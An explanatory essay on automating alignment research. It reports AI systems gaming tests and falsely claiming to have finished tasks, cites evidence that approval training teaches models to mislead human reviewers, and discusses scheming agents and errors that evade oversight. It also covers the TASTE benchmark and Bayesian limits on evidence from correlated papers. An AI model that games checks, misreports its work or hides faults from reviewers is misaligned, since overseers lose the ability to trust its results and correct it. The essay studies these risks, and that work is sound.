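Another reader thought the worry applied only to a model trained on people's ratings of its research. The reader argued that a model trained to imitate existing alignment research would not be rewarded for misleading reviewers, so its proposals should be about as trustworthy as the work it imitates. The reader conceded that such a model might still develop its own aims.

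Picking the best of twenty proposals from a model that imitates human researchers multiplies the risk of a misleading one by at most twenty. Training a model for reviewers' approval has no such limit. A mistake that a human researcher would make once in a billion proposals can become the model's usual output if reviewers like it.

The weakness of having a model imitate researchers is that it may learn how good research reads before it learns how researchers get things right. Suppose the researchers in the example get 99% of steps right, and the model gets 90% right while sounding just as competent. The share of 100-step plans that are entirely right then falls from 37% to one in 38,000.

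### Errors where reviewers don't look

Approval training can cause problems even if a model has no hidden aims, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps research the safety of the next. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They set aside the possibility that the agents doing the research are also scheming.

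Some of this research has clear standards of success, such as whether code runs. Other tasks are *fuzzy*, meaning that it is hard to specify what a good answer would be. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They are difficult to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research contains many tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot safely test a dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about.

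If people reward a model for research they approve of, they discourage the errors they notice and may reward the ones they miss. The errors that remain will tend to be ones these people don't notice, so a later reviewer with the same blind spots will find little wrong.

This doesn't yet show that training makes the research worse. Suppose reviewers can see nine-tenths of the faults in plans by the author who gets 99% of steps right. If training removes those faults and leaves the others alone, the share of plans that are entirely right will rise from 37% to 90%, and every remaining fault will be one reviewers can't see. If the model instead learns to disguise the visible faults, the share will stay at 37%. Reviewers will find nothing to object to in either case, so they can't tell from the plans whether training has corrected the faults or hidden them.

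Experiments can help to distinguish the two. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval and had people judge their answers under time pressure. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and 18 for programming problems. Those models are far weaker than current ones, and a few minutes' checking is much less thorough than expert review.

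Yang and Shi's more recent experiment with an AI judge supports the same conclusion, but it changed a model's instructions rather than the model itself. Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures from developers' own reports on models released in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that strong models sometimes misreport their work when they can't do what they were asked, but not that training for approval caused it. A reviewer can also catch this kind of false claim fairly easily by running the code.

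Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers might miss a model's errors. A model can make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. But strange mistakes are sometimes easier to spot than familiar ones. A model can also produce more papers than reviewers have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

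In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because an overconfident assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is strong for the last assessment before such a release, but weaker for research on today's systems, where people can often find a mistake and recover from it.

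They see two ways to train models for work that people can't judge well, and neither is ready. One is to train a model on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. To check whether it has, someone must be able to judge the harder task or have a reliable theory of how models generalise. The other is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one of these, *debate*, two AI systems argue until they isolate a single point that a person can judge. But some of the smaller questions that a problem is broken into will also require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. The answers must then be combined, which is hard if they share a mistake.

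Researchers can test such methods on questions that experts can answer but the reviewers cannot. If a method helps non-experts reject bad proposals in these tests, it would be worth trying in fields where there are no experts. Success in the tests would be only indirect evidence that the method works in those fields, because errors that nobody can detect may differ from the ones experts can.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

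A reviewer can make mistakes when combining evidence from several papers, even if each paper is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all mislead the reviewer in the same direction.

If each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 when the system is safe and 0.3 when it isn't, one "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten independent "safe" reports have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which would turn even odds into near certainty.

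Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, and that they will then all report "safe" whatever the truth. The probability of ten "safe" reports is

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.479, if the system is safe
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.200, if it isn't

The likelihood ratio is now about 2.4. A reviewer who began with even odds should assign a probability of 71% to the system being safe, instead of 99.998%. The possibility of a false assumption limits the ratio, just as the possibility of an unconceived explanation limited the support for supersymmetry. Reducing the probability of a false assumption from 20% to 1% would raise the ratio only to about 35.

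In this example, a single "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, so the other nine papers add almost nothing. Three unanimous papers would be better evidence than ten, with a ratio of 3.5. Even if the system is safe and the assumption is true, each paper has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, so ten papers will usually include at least one. If there are none, the reviewer should begin to suspect the assumption. If the system was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, ten "safe" reports raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 59%.

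A dissenting paper can therefore be good news. If nine papers report "safe" and one doesn't, the shared assumption can't have failed in the way described, because it would have made all ten agree. The likelihood ratio is then 3⁹ × 0.1 / 0.7, or about 2,800 in favour of safety. (This depends on a false assumption forcing every paper to report "safe". If it only made that report more likely, the difference would be smaller.)

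The same ten papers would be much stronger evidence if they relied on different assumptions from one another. In the next table, each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false, and if it is false, every paper that depends on it reports "safe".

| How the ten papers are divided | Likelihood ratio if all report "safe" |
|---|---|
| All ten share one assumption | 2.4 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption | 11 |
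| Five groups of two, each with its own assumption | 290 |
| Ten papers, each with its own assumption | 1,600 |
| No assumption can fail | 59,000 |

A reviewer can often learn more by checking an assumption that several papers share than by commissioning another paper that makes it. But the reviewer has to know what the papers share, which may be a method, human reviewers, or an AI author whose training gave it a particular bias. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair is independent. For example, take three facts about two fair coin tosses: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts gives no information about either of the others, but any two determine the third.

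Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer then has to trust the agent's choice. Because the agent makes the selection, a small set of papers that agree may be the set it judged most convincing.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, tests how well current AI models can judge safety proposals. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

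Every proposal in the test came from an AI system. The team collected 93 proposals that people had presented in an Anthropic research programme, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted them. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of these questions, using software that gave it paper summaries and filtered its drafts. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the new proposals. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

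At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because a single proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

| Judgements compared | Agreement with other researchers |
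|---|---|
| All judgements, before discussion | 53% |
| All judgements, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident judgements, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident judgements, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test (estimate) | 77% |

This selection was sensible, since a test needs answers that people can agree on. But the 77% therefore comes from unusually clear cases and doesn't measure how reliably an expert would judge an ordinary proposal. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was slightly lower afterwards across all judgements.

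The estimate is itself uncertain because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore compared scores from different people, which it could do for 85 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement for the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

An agreement rate of 53% would leave room for a little skill. If two researchers each identify the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 53% when a is about 62%. One researcher's preference would then multiply the odds that a proposal is the better one by only 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6. A generator with a good record could easily provide stronger evidence than that, so the origin of an ordinary proposal still matters a good deal after a reader has judged it.

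Shared prejudices could produce the same agreement with less skill. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether models share the researchers' taste, not whether that taste is right. About a sixth of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which is easy to correct. More often, researchers expected different things from a technique or a future AI system (23%), or weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%).

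The optimizer's curse also applies to the models' results. Baig and colleagues compared 19 models. If every model had guessed on 92 independent pairs, each score would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the best score would be about 60% on average. This effect may not fully explain Fable 5's score, however. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Chance seems less likely to produce both improvements, although the two formats used the same pairs.

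Some of the models' failures had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that came from a shared question. Better instructions or training might fix these faults quickly, so the gap between 60% and 77% may not last.

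Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the test can't show whether a reviewer should trust an AI system's proposals less than a person's. The test also covers only proposals for empirical research.

### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that this kind of alignment research should be much easier to hand over to AI systems than the rest. He separates tasks that aim to raise a number, research that resembles ordinary science, and *conceptual* research, where experiments and formal methods don't help much and people can only think about whether an idea is right. He classifies research by how people can check the result, regardless of how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it made predictions that others could test.

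He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, since people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He hopes that AI systems could then do a large amount of empirical work on how to supervise and understand AI systems, which would make it safer to automate the conceptual part. This order is reasonable, but the two parts are hard to separate. A careful experiment can still measure something other than what the researchers think it does, and noticing this takes conceptual work. If an AI reviewer points out a missing idea, people can often check whether it is right, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they learn only that it didn't find anything.

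TASTE complicates this optimism because it found that experts disagreed about half the time on which of two empirical proposals was better, before anyone had run the experiments. Results would settle some of those disagreements, but a grant panel has to choose before seeing them. An empirical proposal's origin therefore matters more when the panel is deciding whether to fund it than after the experiment.

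Automated researchers already do well on some problems with a clear measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues mention agents that worked on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers, as a future system might have to learn from people less capable than itself. The measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 90% with perfect teaching, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 81% after learning from the weak one has recovered 21 of those points, or 70%. In a result from August 2026, automated researchers went further and mitigated ten measurable alignment failures.

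When a failure can be measured well, anyone can retest a proposed remedy on fresh cases, so it matters little who proposed it or how many others the agent tried first. But the ten successes are weak evidence about failures that nobody knows how to measure. People will naturally give automated researchers the measurable problems first.

The measure may also fail to capture what people care about. A remedy can reduce deception in every available test and leave it unchanged in situations the tests don't cover. For now, people mostly choose the measures and agents try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose the measures too, and warn that a flaw in one would carry over into all the research that uses it. A reviewer would then need to know where the measure came from, even if the score had undoubtedly improved.
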